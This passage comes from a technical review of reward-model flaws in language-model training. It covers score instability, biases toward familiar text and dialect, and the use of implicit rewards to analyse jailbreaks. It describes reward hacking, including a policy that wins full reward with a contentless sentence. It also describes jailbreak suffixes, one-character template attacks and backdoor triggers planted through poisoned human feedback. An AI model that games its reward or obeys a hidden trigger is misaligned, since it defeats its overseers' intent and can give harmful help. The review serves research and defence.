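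Some of these edits may change more than the wording. In one published example, a user says that getting drunk makes them feel better. The original reply gently suggests that they may drink to cope with stress. The edited version opens with "Wow" and calls alcohol the user's "go-to". The advice is the same, but a person could reasonably prefer the original. Adding a warning that an answer may be misleading also makes a claim about the answer, so giving the edited reply a lower score is not obviously a mistake.

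The same doubt applies to some of the edits in reWordBench, a benchmark of 28 transformations intended to preserve meaning. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) reports that even the benchmark's minor edits cause large drops in reward models' accuracy. Some transformations follow templates that guarantee the same meaning, but others imitate the untidiness of real text and may not preserve the meaning perfectly, so the drops they cause are harder to interpret.

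### Tests of process reward models

A process reward model scores each step of a worked solution, usually in mathematics, where it is easier to check whether an edit damages the answer. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) tested two seven-billion-parameter models of this kind, one from Skywork and one from Alibaba's Qwen team. Both score from 0 to 1. Skywork's model estimates the chance that the solution will succeed, and the researchers used its score at the last step. Qwen's model is designed to find the first wrong step, so they used the lowest score of any step.

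They used GPT-4o to make eight kinds of edits to existing problems and solutions, producing thousands of pairs. GPT-4o also checked that each edit matched the intended kind, and people reviewed pairs whose score changed by more than 0.5. The table shows the average change in score, with the standard deviation in brackets.

| Edit | Qwen model | Skywork model |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrase the solution | −0.01 (0.03) | −0.02 (0.05) |
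| Use more words | −0.01 (0.02) | −0.03 (0.06) |
| Use fewer words | −0.01 (0.02) | −0.04 (0.07) |
| Reorder a step | −0.03 (0.08) | −0.02 (0.05) |
| Change the numbers in the question only | −0.85 (0.25) | −0.45 (0.30) |
| Add an unfounded assumption | −0.78 (0.35) | −0.15 (0.30) |
| Attach the solution to another question | −0.32 (0.35) | −0.20 (0.25) |
| Remove the question | −0.07 (0.15) | −0.20 (0.25) |

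Rephrasing hardly changed the scores, although it can replace most of the words in a step. Changing the numbers in the question had a large effect. In the published example, a three-mile walk five times a week becomes an eight-mile walk seven times a week, while the solution still uses the old numbers. If this edit of about two tokens lowered the score by 0.85, the average drop on the Qwen model, the score would change by about 0.4 per token on a scale that spans only 1 point. The drop is warranted because the solution no longer answers the question.

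In response to unfounded assumptions, many of the Qwen model's scores fell by the full 1 point and many others hardly changed. If every change had been either −1 or 0, an average of −0.78 would mean that the model detected 78% of the bad solutions. Using the lowest step score as the solution's score encourages this pattern, because one low-scoring step brings the whole solution close to 0, while a flawed step that scores high leaves the solution's score unchanged.

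Tiwari and colleagues count the unchanged scores as failures, but some may not be. In their example, the added sentence assumes that two numbers are greater than 20 and then proceeds "accordingly". The check confirmed that the assumption was there, but not that it made the result wrong, and an assumption that doesn't affect the answer deserves a smaller penalty than one that leads to a wrong answer. The results for mismatched questions are also hard to use because the paper's text and averages conflict. According to the text, Skywork's model reliably penalised the mismatch, with most scores falling by about 0.8, while Qwen's mostly ignored it, but the averages suggest the opposite.

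Rephrasing changed scores much more for solutions produced by training against a reward model than for ordinary solutions. Tiwari and colleagues trained a small language model against a smaller, 1.5-billion-parameter version of Skywork's process reward model, using problems from AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition. On new problems, the trained policy's solutions scored 0.641 on average, compared with 0.246 before training. Rephrasing them without changing the mathematics lowered the average to 0.472, whereas the same kind of edit lowered the scores of ordinary solutions by about 0.02 on the larger Skywork model. The difference in model size may explain part of this, but a policy trained against a reward model also tends to find wording that raises its score. A test for unwarranted jumps should therefore include text produced by the optimisation as well as benchmark text.

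### Small changes to the reward function

In *The Policy Cliff*, Xu describes another kind of instability. In a reward discontinuity, the reward function stays the same and a small edit to the text changes the score a lot. In a policy cliff, the possible texts stay the same and a slight change to the reward function can completely change the best policy. This requires different responses with nearly equal scores, the opposite of the condition for a reward discontinuity.

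Suppose a prompt has two good responses, a short one that scores 1.00 and a long one that scores 1.01. A policy that maximises reward always writes the long one. If retraining the reward model lowers the long response's score to 0.99, the best policy always writes the short one. Xu proves that when two options tie exactly, an arbitrarily small change in the reward can flip the choice.

A KL penalty turns the flip into a gradual shift. If the reference model writes the two responses equally often, the exact solution for the best policy gives these shares:

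| Penalty coefficient $\beta$ | Long response when it scores 1.01 | Long response when it scores 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no penalty) | 100% | 0% |
| 0.001 | 99.995% | 0.005% |
| 0.01 | 73% | 27% |
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 47.5% |

At $\beta = 0.1$, the retraining changes the policy's choice only 5% of the time. When the rewards are this close, the choice depends mostly on the reference model. If the reference model wrote the short response nine times out of ten, the policy would write the long one 10.9% of the time before the retraining and 9.1% after it. A drawback of the smoothing is that the policy responds just as weakly to a 0.01 difference that reflects real quality.

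Xu's formal guarantee is for an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for spreading its probability over many options. This has the same effect as a KL penalty whose reference model gives every option equal probability. For a single choice, the probability that moves from one option to another is at most the largest change in reward divided by twice the bonus's coefficient. In the example, this limit is 0.02 / 0.2, or 10%, and the actual shift is 5%.

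Ties are common. When the reward depends only on whether the final answer is right, all correct responses earn the same score, and Xu argues that this makes cliffs more frequent. Grouping scores into clusters, as *Discretizing Reward Models* recommends, also creates exact ties. Ties do little harm under a KL penalty, because the reference model's probabilities then determine the choice between tied responses. Without the penalty, the choice may depend on chance details of training.

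Xu also reports an experiment with a 72-billion-parameter model trained on safety, human-values and general prompts, with a separate reward model for each. Two training runs differed only by a slight change to the safety reward model, but the resulting policies performed very differently on safety and human-values benchmarks. In a third run, removing about 200 ambiguous prompts from the training data also made a large difference. These results fit the theory but are weak evidence for it. Xu notes that repeated runs often differ because of training noise, so one would need several runs with identical settings to know how much of the shift came from the reward.

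An aligned policy's behaviour can also change abruptly when only its input changes. A chat template is the fixed text that a developer's software wraps around each user's message. In *Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment*, Lin, Brown and colleagues (2025) found that adding one character to the end of the template made most of the open chatbots they tested much more likely to comply with harmful requests. Llama 2 and Llama 3 were almost unaffected. They trace the effect to the contexts in which the character appears in pretraining text, which make some models more likely to begin a list than a refusal. Ordinary users cannot usually edit the template. The experiment tested policies and involved no reward model, so the reward for refusing could have been the same with and without the character.

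### Why flat regions may be safer

Ackermann and colleagues argue that reward hacking often happens at sharp peaks of the reward, where a slightly different response would score much lower. They assume that real quality changes gradually, so if the reward model scores two similar responses very differently, it must be wrong about how much they differ in quality.

They turn this into a lower limit on the reward model's error. Let $\delta$ be the distance within which two responses count as close, and let $L\delta$ be the largest difference in real quality that two close responses can have. Let $P$ be the chance that two responses drawn from the policy are close and yet differ in score by more than $K$. For any $K$ above $L\delta$, the reward model's Bradley–Terry loss exceeds that of a perfect reward model by at least

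$$2\,\big(\sigma(K) - \sigma(L\delta)\big)^2 P, \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

If close responses can differ by at most 0.5 in real quality, but a tenth of the policy's pairs are close and differ by more than 4 in score, the extra loss is at least 0.026. A policy that avoids regions where the score changes sharply has a smaller share $P$ of such pairs, which reduces this source of error.

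Gradient regularisation is meant to steer a policy towards flat regions, where slightly different weights would earn about the same reward. In addition to raising the reward, training penalises the squared size of the gradient of the average reward with respect to the policy's weights. The penalty requires a second gradient calculation, which in one experiment raised the time for each update from 60 to 150 milliseconds. This increase was negligible compared with the 7.4 seconds spent generating the responses.

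They compared this with the KL penalty and with no penalty, using Qwen 2.5 chatbots. One task was to follow general instructions, and GPT-4.1 Nano judged whether each answer beat a reference answer. Another was school mathematics, where a small language model judged the answers to set the reward and the researchers checked the final answers separately.

| Training | Instructions: answers that beat the reference (3 billion parameters) | Mathematics: correct answers (1.5 billion parameters) |
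|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 26.3% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 44.2% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 52.8% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularisation | 59.2% | 67.8% |

With no penalty, the mathematics policy almost stopped giving correct answers. In a similar run with a smaller policy, the gradient grew as the responses began to fill with brackets and invented formatting tags, which the judge scored highly. On the instruction task, the method's advantage over the KL penalty was only 1.6 points for the two smaller chatbots. The method works in these tests, but they don't establish that flatness is the reason. In a summarisation experiment, the gradient and the reward model's error fell together, as the theory predicts, but training progress may explain both.

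The theory covers policies that choose from a continuous range of actions, and applying it to text requires a distance between responses. If that distance counted edited tokens, the assumption that quality changes gradually would fail whenever "safe" became "not safe". Ackermann and colleagues suggest measuring distance in meaning instead, for example with a language model's hidden representations. The difference between the two drug answers' scores would then not count as steep, but only if the representations place the answers far apart.

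Reward models can also be wrong in flat regions. Ackermann and colleagues list this as a limitation, though they know of no reward model with flat but incorrect peaks. Tiwari and colleagues may have found one in the 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork model. They searched for a 100-token string that would raise the model's scores when added to flawed solutions, and the average rose from 0.24 to 0.95. When they varied the string, the volume under the surface formed by the scores was 2.2 times as large as around random strings. They interpret this as a wide region of high reward, but the volume also grows with the height of a peak, so it is not a clean measure of width.

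The other example came from training a policy against the Qwen process reward model. Within 100 training steps, the average reward reached 1.0 and accuracy fell to 0%. The policy had learned to answer every problem with one sentence saying it would solve the problem step by step. The sentence contains no mathematics, so the reward model detected no wrong step in it. Once a policy always writes the same response, all its samples for a prompt earn the same reward. The training algorithm compares each sample's reward with their average, so the gradient is zero, and a penalty on the gradient's size would not move the policy away from that response.

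## Preference for fluent and familiar text

The sentence that received full marks from the Qwen process reward model was fluent English with no mathematics, whereas TOMPA's gibberish outscored GPT-5's answers. Studies of less extreme text suggest that reward models give somewhat higher scores to responses that are familiar in some way. These studies measure four different properties, and a text can have one without the others.

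Word frequency is how often people use a word regardless of context, whereas perplexity depends on context. "Habeas corpus" consists of rare words, but a language model predicts it easily after "a writ of", while "of the and to" consists of very common words in an order that is improbable under a language model. Two texts can also be equally fluent overall but differ in style, so that a Qwen model predicts one better and a Llama model the other. A sentence can follow the rules of standard written English and still be improbable, as in "The teapot resigned from parliament."

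*Artificial Hivemind* (2025), a study of how alike language models' answers are, uses low perplexity as a proxy for fluency and coherence. It measures separately how well perplexity and reward-model scores track human ratings. This is sensible because nothing in a reward model's training requires its scores to agree with perplexity.

### Common words

In 2025, Christian and colleagues tested whether word frequency affected the scores from their exhaustive search of one-token answers. They took frequencies from a large collection of written and spoken British English and regressed each word's score on the logarithm of its frequency, first alone and then with the word's emotional tone included. The table gives the number of reward models, out of ten, whose scores rose with frequency by a statistically significant amount.

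| Prompt | Frequency alone | Controlling for emotional tone |
|---|---|---|
| "best thing ever" | 10 | 2 |
| "greatest thing ever" | 8 | 5 |
| "worst thing ever" | 7 | 8 |

Most of the frequency effect for "best" disappeared once the regression separated frequency from tone. Positive words are the right kind of answer to that question and are also more common in English than negative ones, so part of the effect of tone had appeared as an effect of frequency in the first regression. For "worst", the right answers are negative words, which are rarer. The two influences therefore worked against each other, and the frequency effect became stronger once they were separated.

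Across the three prompts, the number of significant effects fell from 25 out of 30 to 15 in the second regression, so the evidence that reward models favour common words holds only for some models and some prompts. Many of the effects are probably close to the threshold of detection, because the models score answers to "best" and "greatest" almost identically, yet two effects are significant for one prompt and five for the other. The remaining models may still have a small preference for common words. The second regression can use only words that have a tone rating, which probably makes it less able to detect a small effect.

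Christian and colleagues compare the result with the mere-exposure effect, people's tendency to like things more as they encounter them more often. They suggest that the base model's knowledge of which words are common carries over into the reward model, and that this may contribute to the generic answers chatbots often give. Two other explanations fit the data equally well. Raters may prefer plain words, in which case the effect comes from the preference data. Or common words may make better answers to these questions, because they tend to name broad and important things. For example, "war" is both a more common word than "ransomware" and a more sensible answer to a question about the worst thing ever. If people agree with the reward model on reflection, its preference for common words is not a quirk.

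Comparing words with nearly the same meaning would be a better test of a preference for familiar words. The published rankings contain a few such cases, and the common word does not always score higher. The Gemma-based model from Ray2333 gave "felicity" a score of 4.47 and "JOY" 3.92. It also scored "sonder", which the writer John Koenig coined in 2012, slightly above "HOPE".

### Low perplexity

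Christian and colleagues found large differences between reward models' rankings of answers and the next-token probabilities of ten Gemma language models, which suggests that reward models don't simply favour whatever their base models find probable. "God", "Pizza" and "Chocolate" ranked near the top for the pretrained Gemma models, but not for the instruction-trained versions or the reward models. Adding the reward scores for "best" and "worst" had moved evasive answers such as "depends" to the top and offensive words to the bottom, but adding the log-probabilities did not. Subtracting one log-probability from the other did produce an axis running from love to despair, mainly in the newer and larger models.

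Part of the mismatch arises because these probabilities are for the first token of an answer, not the whole answer. A fair comparison would also include the probability that the response ends after that token. Christian and colleagues describe their comparison as qualitative and leave the full analysis to future work.

Edits to longer responses don't suggest a general preference for low perplexity either. In the search by Wang and colleagues, minor spelling mistakes lowered a Skywork model's reward, while triple spaces between words raised it. Both edits make a text less like ordinary prose, so a model that penalised all improbable text should have penalised both. This model seems to reward some departures from normal text and penalise others.

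### The style of particular language models

Fein and colleagues tested whether reward models favour text that resembles the output of one language model more than that of others. They start with the log-probability that language model $m$ gives to a response, divided by the response's length in bytes, because different models divide the same text into different numbers of tokens:

$$s_m(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{\text{bytes}(y)} \sum_{t} \log P_m(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

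This number mostly reflects how ordinary the text is. To isolate style, they subtract the median value for a panel of other language models:

$$\Delta s_m(x,y) = s_m(y \mid x) - \operatorname{median}_{p \neq m}\, s_p(y \mid x).$$

Suppose a 400-byte response has a log-probability of −200 under one model, or −0.5 per byte, and the median for the rest of the panel is −0.6 per byte. Then $\Delta s_m$ is 0.1, so the response is more typical of that model than of the others. If a rewrite raised the log-probability by 0.1 per byte under every model, $\Delta s_m$ would not change. The measure therefore can't show whether reward rises with fluency in general.

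Fein and colleagues calculated $\Delta s_m$ for ten language models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. The texts were 4,800 responses by 24 language models, with one preferred and one rejected response for each of 2,400 prompts. They also calculated the rank correlation between $\Delta s_m$ and the scores of each of five reward models. The last column of the table gives the average of the absolute values of the ten correlations.

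| Reward model | Correlation for Qwen2.5 7B | Correlation for its own base model | Most negative correlation | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, from Llama 3.1 8B | 0.25 | 0.19 | −0.21 (Llama 2 7B) | 0.11 |
| Skywork, from Qwen3 8B | 0.24 | 0.06 | −0.12 (Llama 2 7B) | 0.09 |
| Skywork, from Qwen3 0.6B | 0.37 | −0.05 | −0.20 (Qwen2.5 0.5B) | 0.12 |
| AllenAI, from Llama 3.1 8B | 0.27 | 0.11 | −0.12 (Gemma 2 9B) | 0.08 |
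| OpenAssistant, from DeBERTa | 0.18 | not in the panel | −0.23 (Gemma 2 9B) | 0.10 |

The average correlation is about 0.1, and each reward model has at least one correlation with a magnitude between 0.2 and 0.4. Squaring a rank correlation gives roughly the share of variation in reward ranks associated with the style measure, which is about 1% for a correlation of 0.1 and 4% to 16% for 0.2 to 0.4. The correlations remained significant when Fein and colleagues changed the panel, replaced the median with the mean, or divided by tokens or characters instead of bytes.

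They suggest that reward models pick up the styles of the language models that wrote much of the public preference data, and that a policy may earn reward for familiar phrasing. The table does not fit this explanation well. Qwen2.5 7B has the highest correlation for all five reward models, including OpenAssistant's from 2023. Alibaba released Qwen2.5 in 2024, so OpenAssistant's model cannot have learned the style from Qwen2.5's text. It must be responding to something associated with text typical of Qwen2.5 7B, such as response quality, topic, or a manner that many chatbots share. The much smaller Qwen2.5 0.5B has negative correlations for all five reward models, though one is not statistically clear. This suggests that a language model's capability matters more than its family's style. But capability does not fully explain the results, since the larger Gemma models have correlations near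 or below zero.

The correlations also pool responses to different prompts. A reward model's scores for different prompts share no common scale, so differences between prompts can create a correlation without any preference for style. For example, if a reward model scored all responses to programming questions higher, and Qwen2.5 7B were relatively good at predicting code, reward would correlate with predictability even if style never affected the choice between two answers. Fein and colleagues found the same problem with length. On one set of responses, the correlation between reward and length averaged 0.316 in absolute value when they pooled the prompts, but only 0.10 within prompts. The correlations for style might also shrink within prompts.

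Counterfactual pairs would test this preference more directly. A researcher could rewrite the same answer in the styles of two language models, check that people find the two versions equally good, and see which one the reward model prefers.

### Standard English

Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, tested how 17 reward models score the same content in White Mainstream English, their term for what many people call standard American English, and in African American Language. African American Language has its own grammar, in which "What my partner iPhone PIN?" is a normal way to ask for a phone's code.

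The study translated 1,843 examples from RewardBench, excluding programming questions, into African American Language, using ten grammar rules and ten rules for spelling words as speakers pronounce them. Speakers of African American Language had checked the rules in earlier work. They rated social media posts translated with the spelling rules 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning but only 3.01 for sounding natural.

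All 17 reward models gave higher average scores to the mainstream English versions of texts than to the African American Language versions, with effect sizes from 0.44 to 1.03. If an effect size here is the average difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences, and the differences are roughly normal, the models scored the mainstream version higher in about 67% to 85% of pairs. Translation into African American Language also made every model less accurate at choosing the better of two responses, by four percentage points on average, and the fall was statistically significant for 12 of them. One model preferred a refusal when a user asked in mainstream English for a partner's PIN, but preferred a reply that disclosed the PIN when the exchange was in African American Language.

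The result was different for 2,365 human-written pairs, mostly tweets in African American Language paired with mainstream versions. Six reward models preferred the mainstream version, nine preferred the African American Language version, and two showed no clear difference. Most of these effects were small. Part of the first result may therefore reflect the slightly unnatural output of the translation rules rather than the dialect. However, the tweets in the second test answered no question, so the reward models had to score them as responses to an empty prompt. For this reason, Mire and colleagues rely mostly on the translated examples.

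The first result is better described as a preference for the variety of English that dominates the data than as a preference for good grammar, since both versions were grammatical in their own variety. Mire and colleagues also found that reward models favour replies in mainstream English when the user writes in African American Language. They leave open how a chatbot should reply in that case, because some speakers may want a reply in their own variety and others may find it condescending.

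### Values inherited from the base model

The best evidence that reward models favour what is familiar to them concerns the meaning of words. In 2026, Christian and colleagues scored words from two published lists that psychologists use to analyse language. One list contains agency words, about individual goals, such as "success" and "skills", and the other contains communion words, about relationships, such as "love" and "friends". They scored the words with the same ten reward models they used in 2025 and their 54 rewordings of the question about the best or worst thing.

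When the question asked for the best thing, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed when the question asked for the worst thing. The differences were of medium size, and they were relative, because even the Llama-based models had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring answers (an average of 3.7 versus 2.3). The Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and no agency words. Including verbs and adjectives, which are not grammatical answers to the question, did not change these leanings, so grammar seems to matter little in one-word answers.

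The same split appeared in the base models. In both the pretrained and the instruction-tuned versions, a small Llama model gave relatively more probability to words of agency, and a small Gemma model gave relatively more to words of communion. A score computed from the two models' probabilities also put "Freedom" at the Llama end and "Love" near the Gemma end.

A base model can influence a reward model's scores in ways that don't reflect a value. On another set of word lists, covering five moral concerns, Llama-based models ranked words about authority higher than Gemma-based models did, both for prompts about the best thing and for prompts about the worst thing. If the Llama-based models scored authority as good, they should have ranked these words lower for the worst thing. More likely, the words are somehow more prominent for Llama regardless of the question.

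To rule out differences in training, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using identical preference data and settings. With about 77,000 Skywork pairs, the gap between the two models was widest at the start, narrowed over roughly the first third of training, and then held steady. The Gemma-based model's scores rose for "choice" and fell for "neighbors", while the Llama-based model's rose for "families" and fell for "accuracy". With a second dataset, they varied the number of pairs from 13,000 to 106,000, and it took about 100,000 to reduce the gap substantially. The choice of dataset made little difference. They used fixed random seeds, so the experiment doesn't show how much the gap would vary between repeated runs.

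More data does not always solve the problem, as two exceptions show. A reward model trained from Qwen2.5 3B favoured communion even more strongly than the Gemma-based one, and its difference from the other two persisted after about 100,000 pairs. On the Skywork data, its own gap between communion and agency did not narrow and may have widened. A large gap also remained between the two Ray2333 reward models that disagreed about "freedom" and "LOVE", although their developers used more than 630,000 pairs. These Generalizable Reward Models (GRMs) keep the base model's language head, and their training includes a term that preserves the ability to generate text. Christian and colleagues consider it possible that this design also preserves the base model's leanings, but they did not test this.

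These leanings may not be quirks. People disagree about whether love or freedom is the greatest thing ever, so neither answer is a mistake. But a developer who chooses a base model for its benchmark results also gets a leaning that no rater expressed.

This influence differs from a preference for text to which the base model assigns high probability. In Fein and colleagues' data, a reward model's scores never had their highest correlation with the probabilities from its own base model, and for the smallest Skywork model that correlation was slightly negative. The two studies suggest that a reward model inherits some of its base model's associations between questions and answers, but not necessarily a preference for the base model's writing style.

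### High-scoring gibberish

The results of searches for extreme scores seem to contradict any preference for fluency. TOMPA's results are the clearest example, but Christian and colleagues also found in 2025 that many of the highest-scoring responses from their GCG search were ungrammatical. They suggested that reward models probably differ in this way from the policies trained with them.

These searches look for the highest scores that any text can get, while the studies of familiar text measure averages over ordinary words and responses. Both sets of results can be right, because there is far more gibberish than prose. When Zhang and colleagues scored random strings with the Llama-based Skywork model, the highest and lowest scores among eight strings for the same prompt were 1.8 points apart on average, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.64 if the scores are normally distributed.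 The average score of TOMPA's strongest attack, 43.78, is then some 73 standard deviations above the random strings' average of −3.42, and a random string has about a one in $10^{1170}$ chance of scoring that high. But Llama's vocabulary allows about $10^{10460}$ strings of 2,048 tokens, so a vast number of them would still reach that score. The real figures could be very different, because nobody knows whether the scores follow a normal distribution so far from the average. The calculation shows only that a low average score for gibberish is weak evidence about its highest scores.

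The low scores of random strings are weak evidence for a fluency preference, because GPT-5's answers are relevant and mostly correct as well as fluent, and random strings are none of these. To isolate fluency, a researcher could compare a good answer with the same words in scrambled order, or score a fluent answer to some other question.

The highest- and lowest-scoring responses contain familiar fragments, but the fragments that score well differ between reward models. The Gemma-based model's best responses contained pieces of friendly replies and its worst were mainly code, whereas some of TOMPA's high-scoring gibberish for the Llama-based Skywork model repeats programming terms such as "Enumeration" and "Concat".

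The evidence therefore shows that a response need not be fluent to score well, but it does not establish a general bonus for fluency among ordinary responses. It supports only weak preferences, which hold for text resembling the training data and differ between reward models. The preference for certain words has the best support, because Christian and colleagues varied the base model and kept everything else the same. The word-frequency effect holds in about half of the cases tested, and the style correlations may partly reflect quality or topic. Other features can easily outweigh each of these preferences, and a strong search will find those features.

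### Readable searches and fluent policies

Until recently, most known adversarial responses were readable, and policies trained against reward models usually write well. Both observations have explanations other than a fluency preference.

A search that rewards readable text, or that rarely produces any other kind, will find readable inputs whatever the reward model prefers. Bukharin and colleagues' attack policy started as a chatbot and wrote its responses directly for the reward model. Wang and colleagues' search started from responses written by a language model. Zhang and colleagues list six earlier kinds of attack on reward models and language-model judges. Only one used unreadable text, and researchers designed it by hand. Unreadable examples may therefore have been rare before TOMPA because of how researchers searched.

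TOMPA has the opposite limitation, because its fixed swap turns ordinary sentences into gibberish and the search starts there. To produce readable prose, the attack policy would have to learn which unlikely token sequences the swap turns into sentences. The comparison with GPT-5 is also uneven, because Zhang and colleagues optimised the gibberish against the reward model but not GPT-5's answers. Their results show that some gibberish outscores good prose, but testing whether the best gibberish outscores the best prose would require searching equally hard for both.

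A policy trained with a KL penalty should write fluently even if fluency does not affect its reward. The optimal policy under this penalty multiplies the reference model's probabilities by a factor that depends on the reward. If every response received the same reward, the policy would be identical to the reference model, which already writes fluently. Without the penalty, the reward alone may not keep a policy fluent, as Ackermann and colleagues saw when a policy trained against a language-model judge began to fill its responses with brackets.

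If a reward model does favour familiar text, the penalty makes the effect larger. Christian and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the interaction between the two needs more work, but a simple case is easy to calculate. Suppose the reward is the sum of a quality score $q(x,y)$ and a small bonus for text that the reference model finds probable, $c \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$. The optimal policy is then

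$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\,1 + c/\beta}\; e^{q(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Suppose two answers are equally good, but the reference model gives the conventional one nine times as often as the unusual one. With no bonus, the policy keeps this ratio of nine to one. With $c = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the exponent is 2 and the ratio becomes 81 to one, so the unusual answer falls from 10% of responses to 1.2%. The bonus favors the conventional answer by only 0.22 points, which corresponds to a 55% preference under the Bradley–Terry formula. A preference this weak would be hard to notice in a few comparisons, but it could remove most of the variety from a policy's answers.

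When the reward model and the reference model come from the same family, as they often do, the base model can therefore affect a policy through both the reward and the KL penalty. Christian and colleagues made this point about values in 2026, noting that methods for reducing the bias carried over by the KL penalty don't remove the reward model's own bias. A researcher can't tell from the policy's output how much each contributed, because both make the same responses more likely, but can separate them by scoring matched pairs with the reward model directly, where the KL penalty doesn't apply.

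## What a jailbreak suffix shows about an aligned policy's reward

Most developers release a policy without the reward model they trained it against, so researchers have to infer what the training rewarded from the policy's behaviour. A jailbreak suffix makes a policy comply with a request it normally refuses, but this alone does not show that the reward was wrong for that request. To show that, a researcher has to estimate the reward from the policy's probabilities and rule out other causes of the failure.

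### Estimating a reward from probabilities

The estimate comes from the exact solution to training with a KL penalty, which for one prompt $x$ is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ is the rescaling factor. To see why no other policy does better, substitute this into the definition of KL divergence. The training objective becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

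The term $\beta \log Z(x)$ is the same for every policy. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is $\pi^*$. For this policy, the implicit reward of a response equals $r(x,y)/\beta - \log Z(x)$, and a researcher can calculate it from the two models' probabilities alone. If a reward model scores a refusal 0.6 points above a harmful answer and $\beta$ is 0.1, the refusal's implicit reward is 6 higher, which means training has multiplied the odds of the refusal over the harmful answer by $e^6$, or about 400.

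This works only if training reached the best policy for the prompt in question. Training averages the objective over a fixed set of prompts, so there is little reason to expect the best policy on prompts unlike those, such as most requests followed by a strange suffix.

The researcher also needs the right reference model, which in RLHF is normally the fine-tuned model, not the pretrained one. With only the pretrained model, the researcher can still calculate a ratio, but it will include the effects of both the fine-tuning and the reward.

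The constant $\log Z(x)$ is less of a problem, because it drops out of any comparison between two responses to the same prompt.

The calculation works even if no reward ever existed. Xie and colleagues note that it applies to any model fine-tuned from the reference model, by whatever method. Christian and colleagues (2026) apply it even to models from different companies, treating Llama as though it had been trained from Gemma. An implicit reward always describes how two models differ, but it matches the training reward only when the assumptions hold.

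### The reward gap

Xie and colleagues use implicit rewards to compare a harmless response $y^+$ with a harmful response $y^-$ to the same prompt. Their reward gap, or ReGap, is

$$\Delta(x, y^+, y^-) = \log \frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}.$$

They call the reward misspecified at a prompt if the gap is negative, and treat a gap close to zero as a warning sign. Taking the difference is especially important when searching for suffixes, because each new suffix changes the prompt and therefore the constant. They also built a system that trains a language model to write readable suffixes that lower the gap.

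The gap predicts jailbreaks well. Among suffixes aimed at the chatbot Vicuna 13B, a randomly chosen success had a lower gap than a randomly chosen failure 97% of the time. The older measure, which uses only the probability of one fixed harmful reply, ranked such pairs correctly 82% of the time. Some of this advantage follows from the gap's definition, which includes the policy's own odds of a harmless reply versus a harmful one.

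### A test on models with implanted backdoors

To check that the gap detects a wrong reward, Xie and colleagues needed policies whose reward was known to be wrong. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) had shown how to make them. An annotator adds a secret trigger phrase to some harmful prompts and marks the more harmful response as the better one. The resulting policy refuses harmful requests unless they contain the phrase. Xie and colleagues used five such models, made by other researchers from Llama 2 7B, each with a different trigger.

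For each test prompt, they sampled a harmless response from the poisoned policy without the trigger and a harmful one with it. They then calculated the gap between the two responses with different suffixes added to the prompt. A suffix's misspecification rate is the share of prompts for which the gap is negative.

| Suffix on the prompt | Misspecification rate |
|---|---|
| None | about 20% |
| Triggers belonging to the other four models | about 40% on average |
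| The model's own trigger | about 99% |

The gap can expose a planted fault because a rate of 99% over many prompts is easy to tell from a rate of 40%. It is much less reliable on a single prompt. Even without a suffix, the gap was negative for a fifth of the prompts, although the policy had just written the harmless response to the same prompt. One of the five models had rates above 50% with some of the other models' triggers.

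The 99% is also partly a result of the test's design. The policy itself had written the harmful response in reply to the triggered prompt, so that response was bound to be fairly probable there. Every policy in the test also had a reward that was wrong under its trigger, so the test can't show whether the gap would stay positive when the reward is right and the policy complies for some other reason.

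### How a policy can comply although its reward favours refusal

Rearranging the definition of the gap gives an identity:

$$\log \frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi(y^- \mid x)} = \log \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^- \mid x)} + \Delta(x, y^+, y^-).$$

By definition, the policy's log-odds of the harmless reply equal the reference model's log-odds plus the reward gap, whether or not training reached its optimum. A suffix can therefore undo a refusal by changing either the reference model's log-odds or the reward gap.

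Suppose that, for a plain request, the reference model's log-odds of refusing are −2, so it is about seven times more likely to comply than to refuse. With a gap of +6, the policy's log-odds are +4, and it is about 55 times more likely to refuse. Now suppose a suffix lowers the reference model's log-odds to −8 but leaves the gap at +6. The policy's log-odds fall to −2, so it is about seven times more likely to comply, although its implicit reward favours refusal as strongly as before.

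| Case | Reference log-odds of refusal | Reward gap | Policy log-odds | Chance of refusal, if these were the only two replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | −2 | +6 | +4 | 98% |
| Suffix changes only the reference odds | −8 | +6 | −2 | 12% |
| Suffix changes only the gap | −2 | −1 | −3 | 5% |
| Reference model already refuses | +3 | −1 | +2 | 88% |

A jailbreak therefore does not prove that the reward was misspecified, and the last row shows that a refusal does not prove that it was right.

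The jailbreak could mean that the reward model ranks the replies correctly but makes the difference between them too small. At $\beta = 0.1$, a gap of 6 corresponds to a difference of only 0.6 points in the training reward, which under the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that 65% of people would prefer the refusal. If nearly everyone would, the reward model has underestimated the preference. But the developer could also have prevented the jailbreak with the same reward model by halving $\beta$, which would double the gap to 12 and bring the policy's log-odds back to +4.

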